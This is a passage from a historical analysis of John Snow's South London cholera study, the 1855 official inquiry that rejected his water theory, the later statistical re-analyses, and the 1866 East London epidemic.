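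Snow thought he needed to know only which company supplied each house where someone had caught a fatal case of cholera. He began with 44 deaths in Kennington, a part of Lambeth. Thirty-eight had occurred in houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, four in houses with Lambeth water, and two in houses with pump wells. Farr was so struck by this that he had the registrars of all the southern districts ask the same question about every cholera death after 26 August. Snow undertook to investigate the deaths up to that date. He visited the houses in the areas that both companies supplied, and John Joseph Whiting, a medical man, helped him in the districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall supplied.

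### Snow's figures

Snow gave this table for the first seven weeks of the epidemic, up to 26 August:

| | Number of houses | Deaths from cholera | Deaths in each 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall Company | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth Company | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 59 |

The last column gives deaths per 10,000 houses. For the Southwark and Vauxhall, 1,263 / 40,046 × 10,000 is 315.4. For the Lambeth, 98 / 26,107 × 10,000 is 37.5. The first rate is 8.4 times the second, so Snow said mortality was between eight and nine times as great in houses with the dirty water. The last figure in the table is a mistake, since 1,422 deaths in 256,423 houses is 55 per 10,000.

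Even with that correction, the Lambeth company's customers died of cholera at a lower rate than people in the rest of London, although many of them lived next door to people who drank the dirty water and breathed the same air. A doctor who blamed the air of low-lying South London could not easily explain this.

The gap had been wider in the first four weeks, when Snow traced 286 deaths to houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water and 14 to houses with Lambeth water. These were rates of 71 and 5 deaths per 10,000 houses, and he put the ratio at fourteen to one. More than half of London's cholera deaths in those weeks were among Southwark and Vauxhall customers, who made up little more than a tenth of the population. In the seven weeks after 26 August, the registrars traced 2,353 deaths to Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 302 to Lambeth houses, a ratio of about five to one per house.

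The falling ratio fitted Snow's 1849 view that water caused the first cases and patients then infected those around them, whichever company's water they drank. People also ate and drank away from home. But the later figures were less complete, because the registrars did not learn the water supply in 795 of 3,920 cases.

### What was wrong with the 1855 study

Finding out which company supplied a house was harder than Snow had expected. Many tenants didn't know, because the landlord paid the water rate and often lived elsewhere. When nobody could produce a receipt, Snow took a small bottle of the water and added silver nitrate, which reacts with common salt to form a white solid. A gallon of Lambeth water contained 0.95 grains of salt, while a gallon of Southwark and Vauxhall water contained 37.9, because the tide brought sea water up the river. The test made the difference visible at a glance.

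Eyler points out that Snow seems to have based the test on a single sample from each company. Snow later learned that the salt in the Southwark and Vauxhall's water could vary by a factor of twenty. A twentieth of 37.9 grains is about 1.9, close enough to the Lambeth figure for the two waters to be confused. The damage was probably small, because dry weather kept the river salty during his inquiries and he checked the test in numerous houses where other evidence proved the source. If the salt had fallen, he would have mistaken Southwark and Vauxhall water for Lambeth water, which would have made the difference between the companies look smaller than it was.

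A more serious defect was that Snow didn't know how many people were at risk. The companies had told Parliament how many houses they supplied in total, but not how many in each sub-district. Without those numbers, the 38 deaths against four in Kennington could mean very little. *Historiographical Unpacking* points out that if the Southwark and Vauxhall had served ten times as many houses there as the Lambeth, the two supplies would have been about equally dangerous.

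The worry was partly justified. According to counts that Snow obtained two years later, the Southwark and Vauxhall served about 3,790 houses in the two Kennington sub-districts and the Lambeth about 1,430. The rates were therefore roughly 100 and 28 deaths per 10,000 houses, a ratio of between three and four to one rather than the nearly ten to one it had seemed. The difference was still large, but nobody could have known its size in 1854.

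Snow had hoped to receive the missing numbers before his book went to press. When they did not come, he used the companies' totals. His ratios of fourteen, eight or nine, and five to one compare all the customers of one company with all the customers of the other, including those in districts that only one company supplied. Bermondsey and Rotherhithe, for example, were on low ground by the river and got their company water only from the Southwark and Vauxhall. Only 62 per cent of the people in the combined area lived in sub-districts that both companies supplied. The book therefore described a natural experiment but reported a different comparison, which was open to the old objections about elevation and poverty. Snow didn't make this obvious, and Parkes, who reviewed the book, noticed it only on a second reading.

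### The repair of 1856

The numbers that Snow needed appeared in a report on London's water that John Simon wrote for the General Board of Health. Snow used them in his paper of October 1856, which contains the analysis that many people think is in the book. He could now divide each company's deaths in a sub-district by the number of its customers there. These are five of his results for the first seven weeks, with S&V for the Southwark and Vauxhall:

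| Sub-district | S&V customers | S&V deaths | Lambeth customers | Lambeth deaths | S&V deaths per 10,000 | Lambeth deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Road | 2,872 | 21 | 11,497 | 8 | 73.1 | 6.9 |
| Borough Road | 8,937 | 61 | 6,672 | 7 | 68.2 | 10.4 |
| Christchurch | 2,915 | 11 | 13,234 | 13 | 37.7 | 9.9 |
| Kennington, part 1 | 15,775 | 63 | 2,708 | 5 | 39.9 | 18.4 |
| Lambeth Church, part 1 | 3,113 | 6 | 15,878 | 9 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

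In Christchurch and Lambeth Church, more people died in houses with Lambeth water, but only because the Lambeth company had far more customers there. Comparing death counts instead of rates would have wrongly suggested that its water was more dangerous.

Over all 21 sub-districts where Snow had made the inquiries himself, the rates were 47.2 and 6.8 per 10,000 people, or about seven to one. A few of these sub-districts had only one supplier, but they were so small that leaving them out hardly changes the result. The comparison Snow had wanted to make in 1855 gave a slightly smaller ratio than the one he published, and it answered the main objection. In all fifteen sub-districts where customers of both companies died, the Southwark and Vauxhall's rate was higher. If the water had made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 32,768, the same as getting fifteen heads in fifteen coin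 tosses.

Snow calculated that the whole epidemic killed 160 of every 10,000 people with Southwark and Vauxhall water and 27 of every 10,000 with Lambeth water, a ratio of about six to one. He then used these two rates to predict the deaths in each sub-district from its water supply alone, much as Farr had predicted deaths from elevation. London Road had 2,872 Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 11,497 Lambeth customers, so the rates predict 46 + 31 = 77 deaths (Snow added wrongly and printed 79). That is about 54 per 10,000 customers, and the actual rate was 53 per 10,000 inhabitants. The predicted rate was also close in Rotherhithe, at 160 against an actual 159, and in Battersea, at 152 against 162.

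The estimate was too high for Lambeth Church, part 1, at 49 against an actual 27, and too low for St Olave, at 160 against 201. It was far off for Wandsworth, at 149 against 61, but only about a thousand of the 9,611 people there had water from either company. Snow claimed that the water supply had an "overwhelming influence", and the table largely supports this. Poor and crowded places by the river had few deaths if most of their water came from Thames Ditton, while the "comparatively genteel" Clapham and Battersea had many.

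Snow described the flaws that remained. Simon's report had omitted streets without a cholera death from the sub-district counts. Those streets contained about a ninth of the houses, so both companies' rates were somewhat too high, though the ratio between them should have changed little. Nobody had established the water supply for 623 deaths, so Snow allocated them in the same proportions as the deaths whose supply was known. For weeks five to seven in Whiting's districts, he had estimated the supply from Whiting's data for the first four weeks.

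Simon's own figures showed a smaller difference, 125 against 37 deaths per 10,000, or about three and a half to one. His staff had matched the companies' lists of houses with the official lists of deaths, without visiting anyone. Snow objected that many South London houses had no number, or shared one with another house in the street, and that poor tenants often gave the registrar the wrong number. He had frequently called at two or three doors before he found the right family. These mistakes don't cancel out, because when one company's customers suffer six times as many deaths as the other's, most of the misassigned deaths are moved from the first company to the second, which narrows the gap. Snow's reasoning is sound, but he did not check how many addresses Simon's staff had got wrong.

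The comparison could not, however, show what in the Southwark and Vauxhall's water killed people. Snow argued that ordinary dirt was harmless, since thousands of Londoners drank equally impure water from their own neglected cisterns without ill effect. But he had not counted those people or followed what happened to them. His evidence from Broad Street was better on this question.

### Before and after the intake moved

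The 1855 book also compared cholera deaths in 1849 and 1854 for every sub-district, which did not require knowing who supplied each house. In 1849 the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth companies both supplied sewage-tainted water, but by 1854 only the Southwark and Vauxhall did. Snow noted that deaths had risen where the Southwark and Vauxhall was the only supplier and fallen where the Lambeth had a share of the supply.

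Economists now call this method difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much an outcome changed in a group that experienced some event, and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not. Snow's deaths, divided by the populations from the 1851 census that he gave elsewhere in the book, work out like this:

| Sub-districts | Population | Deaths in 1849 | Deaths in 1854 | Per 10,000 in 1849 | Per 10,000 in 1854 | Change |
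|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with Southwark and Vauxhall only | 167,654 | 2,261 | 2,458 | 135 | 147 | +12 |
| 16 with both companies | 301,149 | 3,905 | 2,547 | 130 | 85 | −45 |

The first group shows what happened without cleaner water, a rise of 12 deaths per 10,000. If the second group would otherwise have changed in the same way, the new intake accounts for the whole difference between a rise of 12 and a fall of 45:

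(85 − 130) − (147 − 135) = −45 − 12 = −57

That is 57 fewer deaths for every 10,000 people. About half the people in the mixed sub-districts had Lambeth water, so the reduction among those who drank it must have been around twice as large, or 114 per 10,000. This is not far from the difference of 133 that Snow found in 1856 by comparing the two companies' customers directly.

The calculation leaves out four outlying sub-districts where the Lambeth was the only supplier in 1854. Falcone, Koschinsky and colleagues (2020), in *John Snow & the Cholera Epidemic in Mid-19th Century London*, explain that three of them had no piped water from the company in 1849 and the fourth had no cholera deaths in 1854.

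The subtraction removes the effect of fixed differences between places, which had complicated every earlier comparison. Battersea and Brixton stood at the same height in 1854 as in 1849, so height cannot explain why deaths rose in one place and fell in another. The subtraction also removes the effect of anything that influenced all of South London equally, such as the weather. It still assumes that nothing else changed in one group and not in the other. If the mixed districts had also got better drains between the epidemics, for example, the calculation would wrongly attribute the drains' effect on deaths to the water.

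Snow's figures for single places make such an accident less likely. Deaths fell most where the Lambeth company had most of the customers, from 215 to 49 in Lambeth Church, part 1, and from 193 to 58 in Waterloo, part 1. In Kennington, part 1, which counted as mixed, they rose from 187 to 303. According to the 1856 counts, nearly six out of seven people with company water there got it from the Southwark and Vauxhall, which explains the rise.

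### The modern dispute

Koch and Denike (2006), in *Rethinking John Snow's South London study*, argued that the 1856 paper contained an unacknowledged methodological and conceptual problem. They recalculated the results by empirical Bayes estimation, which pulls the rates of small areas towards the overall average because a few deaths can change those rates a lot. Some of Snow's rates do rest on very few deaths. His figure of 0.8 per 10,000 for the Lambeth company's customers in Waterloo, part 1, comes from a single death.

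The economist Thomas Coleman, in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (2020), rejects their charge that Snow made "critical, conceptual mistakes" and attributes it to a misreading of Snow's data. He says they chose an unsuitable statistical test, applied it incorrectly, and altered the original figures, which would make their results invalid. When he followed Snow's approach with modern tools, the data strongly supported Snow's claim that water mattered most.

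Coleman had already reached the same conclusion by other methods. *Causality in the Time of Cholera* (2018) used difference-in-differences and a type of regression designed for counts, such as numbers of deaths, and found that both strengthened Snow's case. *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* (2020) again found water to be the main cause. However, the abstract of an earlier version, which The Living Library published as *John Snow, Cholera, and South London Reconsidered*, calls Snow's before-and-after comparison "primitive" and says the paper will point out problems in Snow's analysis.

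Koch and Denike's general worry about small numbers is fair, but it doesn't undermine Snow's main result. Pulling unreliable rates towards an average can shrink the gap between the companies in a sub-district, but it doesn't explain why the Southwark and Vauxhall came out worse in all fifteen. Koch and Denike hoped their correction would revive the study as a teaching example, and did not set out to discredit it.

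## Why the official inquiry of 1855 rejected Snow's explanation

The government also investigated the 1854 epidemic, on a far larger scale than Snow could. On 31 July, with cholera deaths in London rising fast, Parliament refused to renew the General Board of Health, whose reports and leading member, Chadwick, had made many enemies. The next day it created a weaker Board. The new president, Sir Benjamin Hall, assembled a council of eminent doctors to advise him, and five of them formed the Committee for Scientific Inquiries. They reported in July 1855, six months after Snow's enlarged book came out, and rejected his explanation.

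### The committee and its scientists

All five members of the inquiry had ties to sanitary reform, as Paneth and colleagues point out. Neil Arnott, one of the Queen's physicians, had written a medical supplement to an official report on the poor in 1838. Richard Owen had sat on a sanitary commission for London, and John Simon was medical officer of health for the City. The other two, Farr and Baly, had already published judgments of Snow's theory, so they were reviewing their own conclusions. They were still open to his theory, however. Farr had given Snow unpublished death records and asked the registrars to help him.

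Hall appointed three scientists to work for the committee: the meteorologist James Glaisher, the chemist R. D. Thomson and the microscopist Arthur Hill Hassall, who was famous for exposing adulterated food. Their results filled a 352-page appendix with 98 tables and 32 coloured plates. According to the historian Margaret Pelling, this was the first time a government health department in nineteenth-century England had paid for scientific research.

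The contents page of the General Board of Health's *Report of the Committee for Scientific Inquiries* lists about fifteen pages on atmospheric causes, ten on the water supply and three on the outbreak in Soho. Weather also takes up almost a third of the appendix. Observers at 23 stations in and around London recorded humidity, dew point and ozone every day.

*Book Reviews*, a digest of sanitary literature from December 1855, reprints Glaisher's conclusions. All three epidemics had come with high barometric pressure and a mist that was dense on low ground and thin on high ground. In 1849 and 1854 the air was also warm and almost still, and cholera began to decline when the pressure fell and a strong south-west wind began to blow. Later in 1854 the air became stagnant again, and the decline slowed. The pattern was real, but it rested on only three epidemics. Weather also couldn't explain why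 one household suffered more than its neighbour, since both had the same wind and air pressure.

### What the Board's own staff found

Some of the best evidence for Snow came from people who worked for the Board. Thomson ranked the London companies' water by the organic solids in it, and Hassall by the microscopic creatures he could see. Both put the Lambeth company's water first. Thomson put the Southwark and Vauxhall's last, and Hassall put it among the worst. Snow had found the same order in the cholera deaths.

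At Snow's request, the Board also tested water from the Broad Street pump, and Hassall found little life in it. Anyone who judged water by its filth would have taken this as evidence that the water was safe.

Hall sent three inspectors, Fraser, Hughes and Ludlow, to Soho on 5 September, during the outbreak. Their *Report on the Outbreak of Cholera* lists their findings for some 800 houses in schedules and tables. They noted every uncovered cesspool and untrapped drain, and asked where people got their drinking water. At 40 Broad Street they recorded five cholera deaths, a bad smell from a neighbour's water closet, and drinking water from cisterns. They didn't discover that the house's cesspool was leaking into the well beside it.

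One of the inspectors, Fraser, told Snow about the Hampstead widow and the visitor from Brighton. Snow thanked Fraser in his book but didn't mention that Fraser worked for the Board. Paneth and colleagues found no such awkward cases in the committee's report.

Hassall came closest to the cause of the disease. He saw "myriads of vibriones" in every drop of every sample of rice-water discharge he examined under the microscope. Scientists then used "vibrio" for many kinds of small, elongated, moving organisms. To make sure the vibrios had not grown in the vessel, Hassall examined several samples within two hours of their leaving the patient and two more immediately. The vibrios were already there in large numbers, so he concluded that they multiplied in the small intestine while the patient was alive. He found very few in two or three healthy stools.

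Hassall wondered whether the vibrios might cause cholera but decided that they were a by-product. He thought that people took them in with air or dirty water, and that the vibrios flourished because cholera had made the bowel ideal for them. *Book Reviews* summarised his finding as a sign that the discharge was prone to rapid decomposition, which a believer in zymotic theory would expect.

In the same year the microscopist Filippo Pacini saw vibrios in the stools of cholera patients in Florence and drew the opposite conclusion, that they caused the disease, and named them accordingly. Robert Koch, who usually gets the credit, identified the organism almost thirty years later. In 1965 an international commission on the naming of bacteria recognised Pacini's name for it.

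Hassall couldn't tell from his observations whether the vibrios caused cholera or thrived on its effects, since in either case they would swarm in the sick and be scarce in the healthy. He had also seen vibrios in several London wells, but had no way to know whether they were the same kind. Thomson drew the air of hospital wards through distilled water. He found vibrios in the air of a full cholera ward, but also in the air of a sewer, and thought it premature to connect them with the disease. Still, Snow's theory required something that multiplied in the gut and left the body in the discharges. Hassall had just found such a thing, but the committee did not follow it up.

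### The rivalry of foulness

The committee dealt with Broad Street briefly. "After careful inquiry, we see no reason to adopt this belief," it wrote of Snow's explanation. It said nobody had established that cholera discharges had got into the well, or shown that people who drank from it suffered more than neighbours who drank from other sources.

Both criticisms of Snow's book were fair. But the parish inquiry, whose report is also dated July 1855, found how the well had become contaminated. On the second point, the Board was better placed than Snow to make the comparison, since its inspectors had gone from house to house asking about drinking water.

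The committee was much more willing to believe that dirty water did harm in general. Starting from zymotic theory, it argued that because water dissolves air, any change the ferment caused in foul air could also happen in foul water. But it decided on the whole evidence that the differences between parts of London were due "less to the water than to the air".

The committee admitted that it often couldn't tell whether the poison had formed in air or water, because in the worst districts there was "rivalry of foulness between the two". It favoured air because Farr's law linked higher cholera mortality to lower ground, and because the still air, high pressure and warm river that Glaisher had recorded fitted Farr's idea that tainted vapour rose from the Thames at night.

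The committee's theory could easily explain Snow's South London result, since dirtier water gave the ferment more to work on. Farr, writing separately about the epidemic, now agreed that water had spread the cholera matter widely, but he still held that the lungs were the main route. As Eyler explains, Farr argued that foul water constantly gave off vapour from cisterns, taps and drains into the air of every room. On that view, neighbours with different water companies breathed slightly different air, so Snow's comparison could not separate the effect of air from that of water.

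The committee said it had tested its hypothesis against the facts and found that the hypothesis would "include and explain them". Paneth and colleagues object that it would have explained almost any facts. But the claim that air mattered more than water could be tested, and Snow's table counted against it, because the Lambeth company's customers had suffered less than the rest of London. The committee had some excuse for not giving this evidence more weight, since the table had known defects and the committee's own South London figures weren't ready.

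### Did the disagreement matter?

John Sutherland, the Board's chief inspector, understood the dispute. Some people, he wrote, believed that the water contained the specific poison of cholera, probably from patients' evacuations. Others believed that rotting matter in water only made people more likely to catch the disease, as rotting matter in air or food did. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease* reports that Sutherland found "no sufficient proof" for the first view. But he thought the question was "really of no great practical value", since impure water was dangerous either way.

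Both theories supported the largest single measure, moving the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's intake from Battersea, which the law already required. They differed about almost everything else. During the Soho outbreak the authorities spent a good deal on spreading lime in the streets to counteract the vapours, which was useless if Snow was right. Those who ruled out contagion made no provision for isolating patients, or for nursing them in a way that protected the family. Snow wanted people to wash their hands and keep soiled linen apart. The theories also led to opposite advice about a well with clear, pleasant water, such as the one at Broad Street, because someone who blamed filth for cholera had no reason to avoid it.

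### Simon's report of 1856

The committee had asked for a statistical inquiry into South London, probably at Farr's suggestion, but the results came too late for its report. Simon published them in May 1856 in his *Report on the Last Two Cholera-Epidemics of London*. He made the same comparison as Snow and also called it an experiment, but he did not mention Snow.

Simon traced 611 cholera deaths to houses with Lambeth water and 3,476 to houses with Southwark and Vauxhall water, where the death rate was about three and a half times as high. He then left out eleven sub-districts supplied almost entirely by the Southwark and Vauxhall, which Snow had been unable to do in his book. The death rate among the Lambeth's customers was still less than a third of the rate among the other company's customers. He also picked out 45 streets in which each company served 1,517 houses in total. There were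 57 deaths in the Lambeth's houses and 164 in the others. Differences in wealth between streets couldn't explain this gap, because both companies supplied houses in every street.

Simon's staff also looked up how many people had died in the same houses in the previous epidemic, when both companies supplied dirty water. These are his death rates per 10,000, with a rough correction for growth in the number of houses:

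| Company in 1853–54 | 1848–49 | 1853–54 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambeth | 125 | 37 | −88 |
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 118 | 130 | +12 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives −88 − 12 = −100, so the cleaner water was associated with 100 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. Snow's cruder figures for whole sub-districts had given an estimated reduction of about 114.

The geographer Tom Koch claims in *Nobody loves a critic* (2013) that the difference Simon found disappeared in smaller areas, and he treats this as a reason to consider the result suggestive but inconclusive. But Simon wrote that he found the same general result in "almost every separate line of the figures", which persuaded him that the comparison was sound.

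Simon concluded that two-thirds of the Southwark and Vauxhall customers who died would have lived if they had had their neighbours' water. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's view that air counted for more, at least in the districts where cholera was worst. Simon still didn't withdraw that view. He quoted the committee's passage about the ferment and wrote that his figures gave new proof of the part about water and "an indirect confirmation" of the rest. But by his own account the two groups breathed the same atmosphere, so comparing them couldn't show whether foul air causes cholera. His weaker claim, that the facts were consistent with the idea that foul air and foul water "equally may breed and convey the poison", was easier to defend.

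Simon had by now read the parish's report on Broad Street, and he granted that its evidence strongly tended to support blaming the pump. He objected, though, that the well was not unusual, since shallow wells all over London lay close to cesspools and sewers. A professor in Munich, Max Pettenkofer, had also found no connection between such wells and cholera there. This was a good objection if sewage itself was the danger. But Snow thought sewage did no harm until a cholera patient's discharges got into it, so he would have expected the well to be ordinary, and the parish had found a probable patient next door. Simon still counted the well's ordinariness against Snow. From this point, the dismissal of Snow's central claim, that the poison comes only from earlier patients, lasted.

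In an 1857 letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Snow complained about the lack of acknowledgment. Decades later, Simon admitted in his memoirs that Snow's work had probably prompted the inquiry, though he said he had no definite memory of it.

### Parkes's objections

Edmund Parkes, who had traced London's first cases for the old Board in 1848, published the most thorough criticism of Snow's book in April 1855, before either official report appeared. His *Review of Snow's Mode of Communication of Cholera* went through eleven outbreaks one at a time and then turned to South London.

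Parkes's best point was that Snow rarely said how many people had been at risk. He went back to two neighbouring courts in Horsleydown, where Snow had counted eleven deaths in Surrey Buildings and one in the other court. Surrey Buildings had fifteen houses of four rooms, and the other court had ten houses of two. At two people to a room, Surrey Buildings had 120 residents and the other court had 40. The death rate in Surrey Buildings was therefore between three and four times as high, rather than the eleven times suggested by the raw count. Parkes thought the smaller court's better ventilation could account for the remaining difference. At Ilford, in Essex, cholera had occurred in every house in one row except that of a washerwoman who fetched her water from elsewhere. Parkes replied that most people escape cholera anyway, so her escape was unremarkable.

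Parkes also caught Snow assuming what he needed to prove. Snow had attributed the first cases in Horsleydown to cholera evacuations in Thames water. When nurses at Albion Terrace fell ill without drinking the water, he suggested that they had swallowed the poison some other way. In the village of Newburn, near Newcastle, he treated a possible leak from a brook into a well as established. He first credited careful filtering for the Chelsea company's good record in 1849, but when he learned that a prison with very well filtered Thames water had suffered from cholera, he credited the company's reservoirs instead. All these criticisms were sound, as were Parkes's complaints about the salt test and the missing house counts in South London. His first objection, that symptoms which begin in the bowels don't prove that the patient swallowed the poison, was also sound.

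Parkes was less fair about Salford. Twenty-five people had died in thirty houses that used a contaminated well, and nobody had died in sixty nearby houses that used other water. He called this evidence stronger but too meagre to rely on. More detail would have helped, but differences in household size could hardly explain that gap.

Parkes listed three weaknesses in Snow's account of the Broad Street outbreak: Snow had no proof that the water was contaminated, he had not excluded other local causes, and the outbreak had risen and fallen while the water supply stayed the same. The parish inquiry later answered the first objection. It also suggested an answer to the third, because the baby at number 40 died on 2 September and its discharges would then have stopped reaching the well. Parkes also thought that deaths thinning out in a circle around the pump looked more like the effect of air,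 but water would produce the same pattern, since people who live further from a pump are less likely to use it. He added that another pump nearby had notoriously offensive water and little cholera around it. Like Simon's argument about wells, this is evidence against filth as the cause and is consistent with Snow's explanation.

Parkes wrote that the story of the Hampstead widow was "certainly unanswerable" if there was no mistake in it. A few pages later, without finding a mistake or discussing the story further, he concluded that Snow had not proved that water had carried cholera "in a single case".

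Parkes also misread Snow as claiming that cholera spread only through water, though Snow also blamed food and unwashed hands. In his introduction to Parkes's review, the historian Peter Vinten-Johansen describes the exchange as a failure of communication between two men with different ideas of what counts as proof.

Parkes's review did not use the argument that he recalled in 1864, that people had swallowed cholera evacuations without harm. The evidence on that point was mixed. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease* described a dispenser in Newcastle who drank some rice-water discharge by mistake and felt nothing. It also described four young physicians who tasted a patient's intestinal fluid. One, who already had diarrhoea, died of cholera three days later, and another fell ill with similar symptoms. An assistant at a cholera hospital in Berlin did the same and had a sharp attack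 within days. The illnesses prove little, because these men may have caught the disease from their patients in some other way, and the escapes also prove little. Snow argued that the dispenser had escaped because he swallowed too much, just as a whole sack of grain emptied into one hole is unlikely to produce a crop. This did not impress the reviewer, and it was a worse answer than Snow's earlier suggestion that the stomach could destroy the poison.

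Parkes said that if customers of the two companies lived in the same streets, and those with Battersea water suffered greatly while the others suffered little, "the influence of the water would be proved beyond a doubt". He asked the government to investigate at once. Simon's findings from 45 streets met that test thirteen months later. But it could show only that water mattered, and Parkes objected more to the claim that nothing else did. In 1864 he still thought an exclusive water theory was "quite irreconcilable with the history of cholera".

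### Was Snow too exclusive?

Historians still disagree about whether Snow's critics were right to fault him for insisting on a single explanation. Eyler, who builds on Pelling's work, thinks they were. He argues that, by the standards of the time, Snow was a "dogmatic contagionist and premature reductionist" who looked for supporting evidence and was untroubled by the rest, while Farr considered every possible cause and changed his mind as the evidence came in. Koch goes further and presents Parkes as a model reviewer. In his view, Snow had a great idea but rushed to publish it before he had the data, and failed to prove it.

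Paneth and colleagues regard the same exclusiveness as Snow's main strength. Because he allowed only one way of catching cholera, he could think of facts that would disprove his theory, and he looked for them. The committee saw no particular significance in the men at the Broad Street brewery, but Snow knew that if they had been drinking from the pump and staying well, they would have been strong evidence against his theory.

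This is a good account of how Snow chose what to investigate, but it makes his theory sound easier to refute than it was. When people fell ill without drinking the water, he could say that they had swallowed the poison from their hands or drunk the water unknowingly. When the water looked pure, he could say that a tiny amount of poison was enough. Parkes complained that on such terms nobody could ever rule water out. Snow did put the theory at real risk in South London, where he predicted a large difference between neighbours before he knew the answer. Even there, a large difference could show that water was one important route, but not that air was never another. Eyler therefore has a point about the conclusion, even if Paneth and colleagues are right about the method.

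In *How (not) to think about theory-change in epidemiology* (2019), the philosopher Dana Tulodziecki uses the South London study to argue that accounts of scientific controversies concentrate on the winning theory and its author, and so leave out much of what was valuable in the rest. The losing side produced the most careful version of the South London comparison and the first English description of the vibrios in cholera discharges. It also objected that house counts were missing, a gap that Snow acknowledged and fixed in October 1856.

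## The East London epidemic of 1866 and the slow acceptance that followed

Cholera returned to London in the summer of 1866, eight years after Snow's death. Since the 1854 epidemic, the Southwark and Vauxhall company had moved its intake away from Battersea, so its customers drank cleaner water but still lived on the same low ground by the river. Their district should therefore escape this time if water had caused its deaths in 1854, but suffer again if the cause was damp riverside air.

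South London largely escaped the epidemic of 1866. In Rotherhithe, cholera killed 9 of every 10,000 inhabitants, down from 159 in the previous epidemic. South London's water had improved between the two epidemics, but it had also gained new main sewers. North of the Thames, cholera struck the East End, where it stayed mostly within the area supplied by one water company.

### Deaths by week and by district

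These are the weekly cholera deaths in the East End, as Luckin gives them:

| Week ending | 14 July | 21 July | 28 July | 4 Aug | 11 Aug | 18 Aug | 25 Aug | 1 Sept | 8 Sept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | 308 | 818 | 916 | 673 | 369 | 198 | 122 | 74 |

Deaths rose fifteenfold in one week. Over 23 weeks cholera killed 5,548 Londoners, according to the Geological Society's *The Blue Plague*, and 3,909 of them lived in the East End. The death rates for the whole epidemic show how local it was:

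| District | Main water company | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stepney | East London | 116 |
| St George-in-the-East | East London | 97 |
| Poplar | East London | 89 |
| Whitechapel | East London | 76 |
| Mile End Old Town | East London | 64 |
| Bethnal Green | East London | 63 |
| Shoreditch | New River | 11 |
| Rotherhithe | Southwark and Vauxhall | 9 |
| All London | | 18 |

Shoreditch lies next to Bethnal Green but had about a sixth of its death rate. Poverty doesn't explain the pattern inside the East End either. Bethnal Green was notoriously poor and crowded but had the lowest death rate of the six districts, while the rate in Poplar, the least crowded, was one and a half times as high.

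The East London Water Company had two works on the River Lea, one at Lea Bridge and one further downstream at Old Ford. The Medical Officer of Health for Bethnal Green reported that districts supplied from Old Ford had suffered from cholera, while those supplied from Lea Bridge were nearly free of it. This comparison was more informative than the one between companies because it pointed to a particular reservoir.

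### The company's denial

Farr suspected the company by the end of July. On the 31st he told Edward Frankland, a chemist who advised him informally, that the epidemic "quite reminds me of the Southwark slaughter" of 1854. He had studied detailed maps and found that Old Ford had two open reservoirs as well as a covered one.

Charles Greaves, the company's engineer, replied in The Times on 2 August. He accused Farr's office of relying on old maps and said that for several years the company had supplied "not a drop of unfiltered water" for any purpose. The next day Farr asked Frankland's assistant to analyse water from all three reservoirs at Old Ford, and from Lea Bridge before and after filtering. The assistant found nothing wrong with any of the samples.

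This result helped the company a good deal, though it deserved little weight. Robert Koch explained a generation later, in *Professor Koch on the Bacteriological Diagnosis of Cholera*, that chemists mainly examined what was dissolved in water, whereas a filter removes what floats in it. A chemist could therefore hardly tell filtered water from unfiltered, let alone find a cholera germ. Chemists also disagreed about the dissolved matter. For July 1866, Frankland reported 1.40 grains of organic matter in a gallon of the company's water, and Henry Letheby, the medical officer for the City of London, reported 0.40, though they may have taken their samples from different pipes.

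By Christmas, Greaves had admitted that there was an "implied sanction" to use unfiltered water when demand was exceptionally high. His excuse was that Letheby, who tested the company's water regularly, had assured him that the stored water was of the highest standard. The company also had a practical reason to bypass its filters in summer, when slimy algae clogged them.

In February 1867 Captain Tyler, an inspector for the Board of Trade, had an Old Ford reservoir nearly emptied. The Medical Officer of Health for Bethnal Green waded into it with about thirty scientific gentlemen and saw foul water oozing in from various places. Nobody had cleaned the reservoir since it was built in 1855. Investigators concluded that sewage from West Ham's new sewers had got into it.

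The British Medical Journal later printed evidence that the company had also delivered unfiltered water several times in 1864 and 1865. London had no cholera epidemic in either year, as Snow would have expected if no patient's discharges had reached the reservoir. A believer in zymotic theory could reply that the ferment had not yet arrived from abroad, but then the timing of the deaths would have depended on the ferment rather than the filth.

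### A law about water, not cholera

The company had broken the Metropolitan Water Act of 1852, which required adequate filtration and prohibited open reservoirs within five miles of St Paul's Cathedral. Luckin argues that the debate of the early 1850s was mostly about who should control London's water, politically and economically, and that Parliament had not been trying to keep cholera out of the pipes. Disease was a secondary concern.

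So the company was guilty whatever the cause of cholera, and its critics could be angry without accepting Snow's theory. The British Medical Journal still favoured a version of miasma theory when it published the evidence against the company. The Lancet accused the directors of exploiting the fact that no chemist could identify the poison. In July 1867 the directors asked the Board of Trade for what amounted to a pardon, and the Board refused.

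### What the medical officers believed

By 1866 each London district had its own medical officer of health. Most of them either did not blame the water or blamed it only as one nuisance among many. The acting officer for Mile End Old Town, in the middle of the outbreak, said he had "never seen or read a single reliable fact" in favour of the water theory. The officer for Kensington noticed that mortality differed between the areas supplied by three water companies, but attributed the difference to drains, overcrowding and clay soil.

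They did not agree on an alternative. The officer for Greenwich found that cholera was worse closer to the Thames. Thomas Orton, the officer for Limehouse, reported that no one had died of it along a mile and a half of the water's edge, and he considered the river a protection.

The officers still counted bad water among the problems to fix. They campaigned for a constant supply, because the companies turned the water on for only part of the day and people had to store it in butts and cisterns. The Bethnal Green officer once pointed out a comb at the bottom of a family's water butt and found it still there nearly three weeks later. Officers could support this reform whether they objected to dirty cisterns because of the vapours they gave off or because people drank from them. Many never decided between the bad-air and bad-water theories.

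### Orton's case against the water

Orton's report to his local board in November 1866 is the most interesting statement of the opposition, because he had found the idea "plausible" and almost conclusive when Farr first blamed the water. His *Special Report upon the Cholera Epidemic of 1866* describes how he changed his mind when he looked at who had died in his own district.

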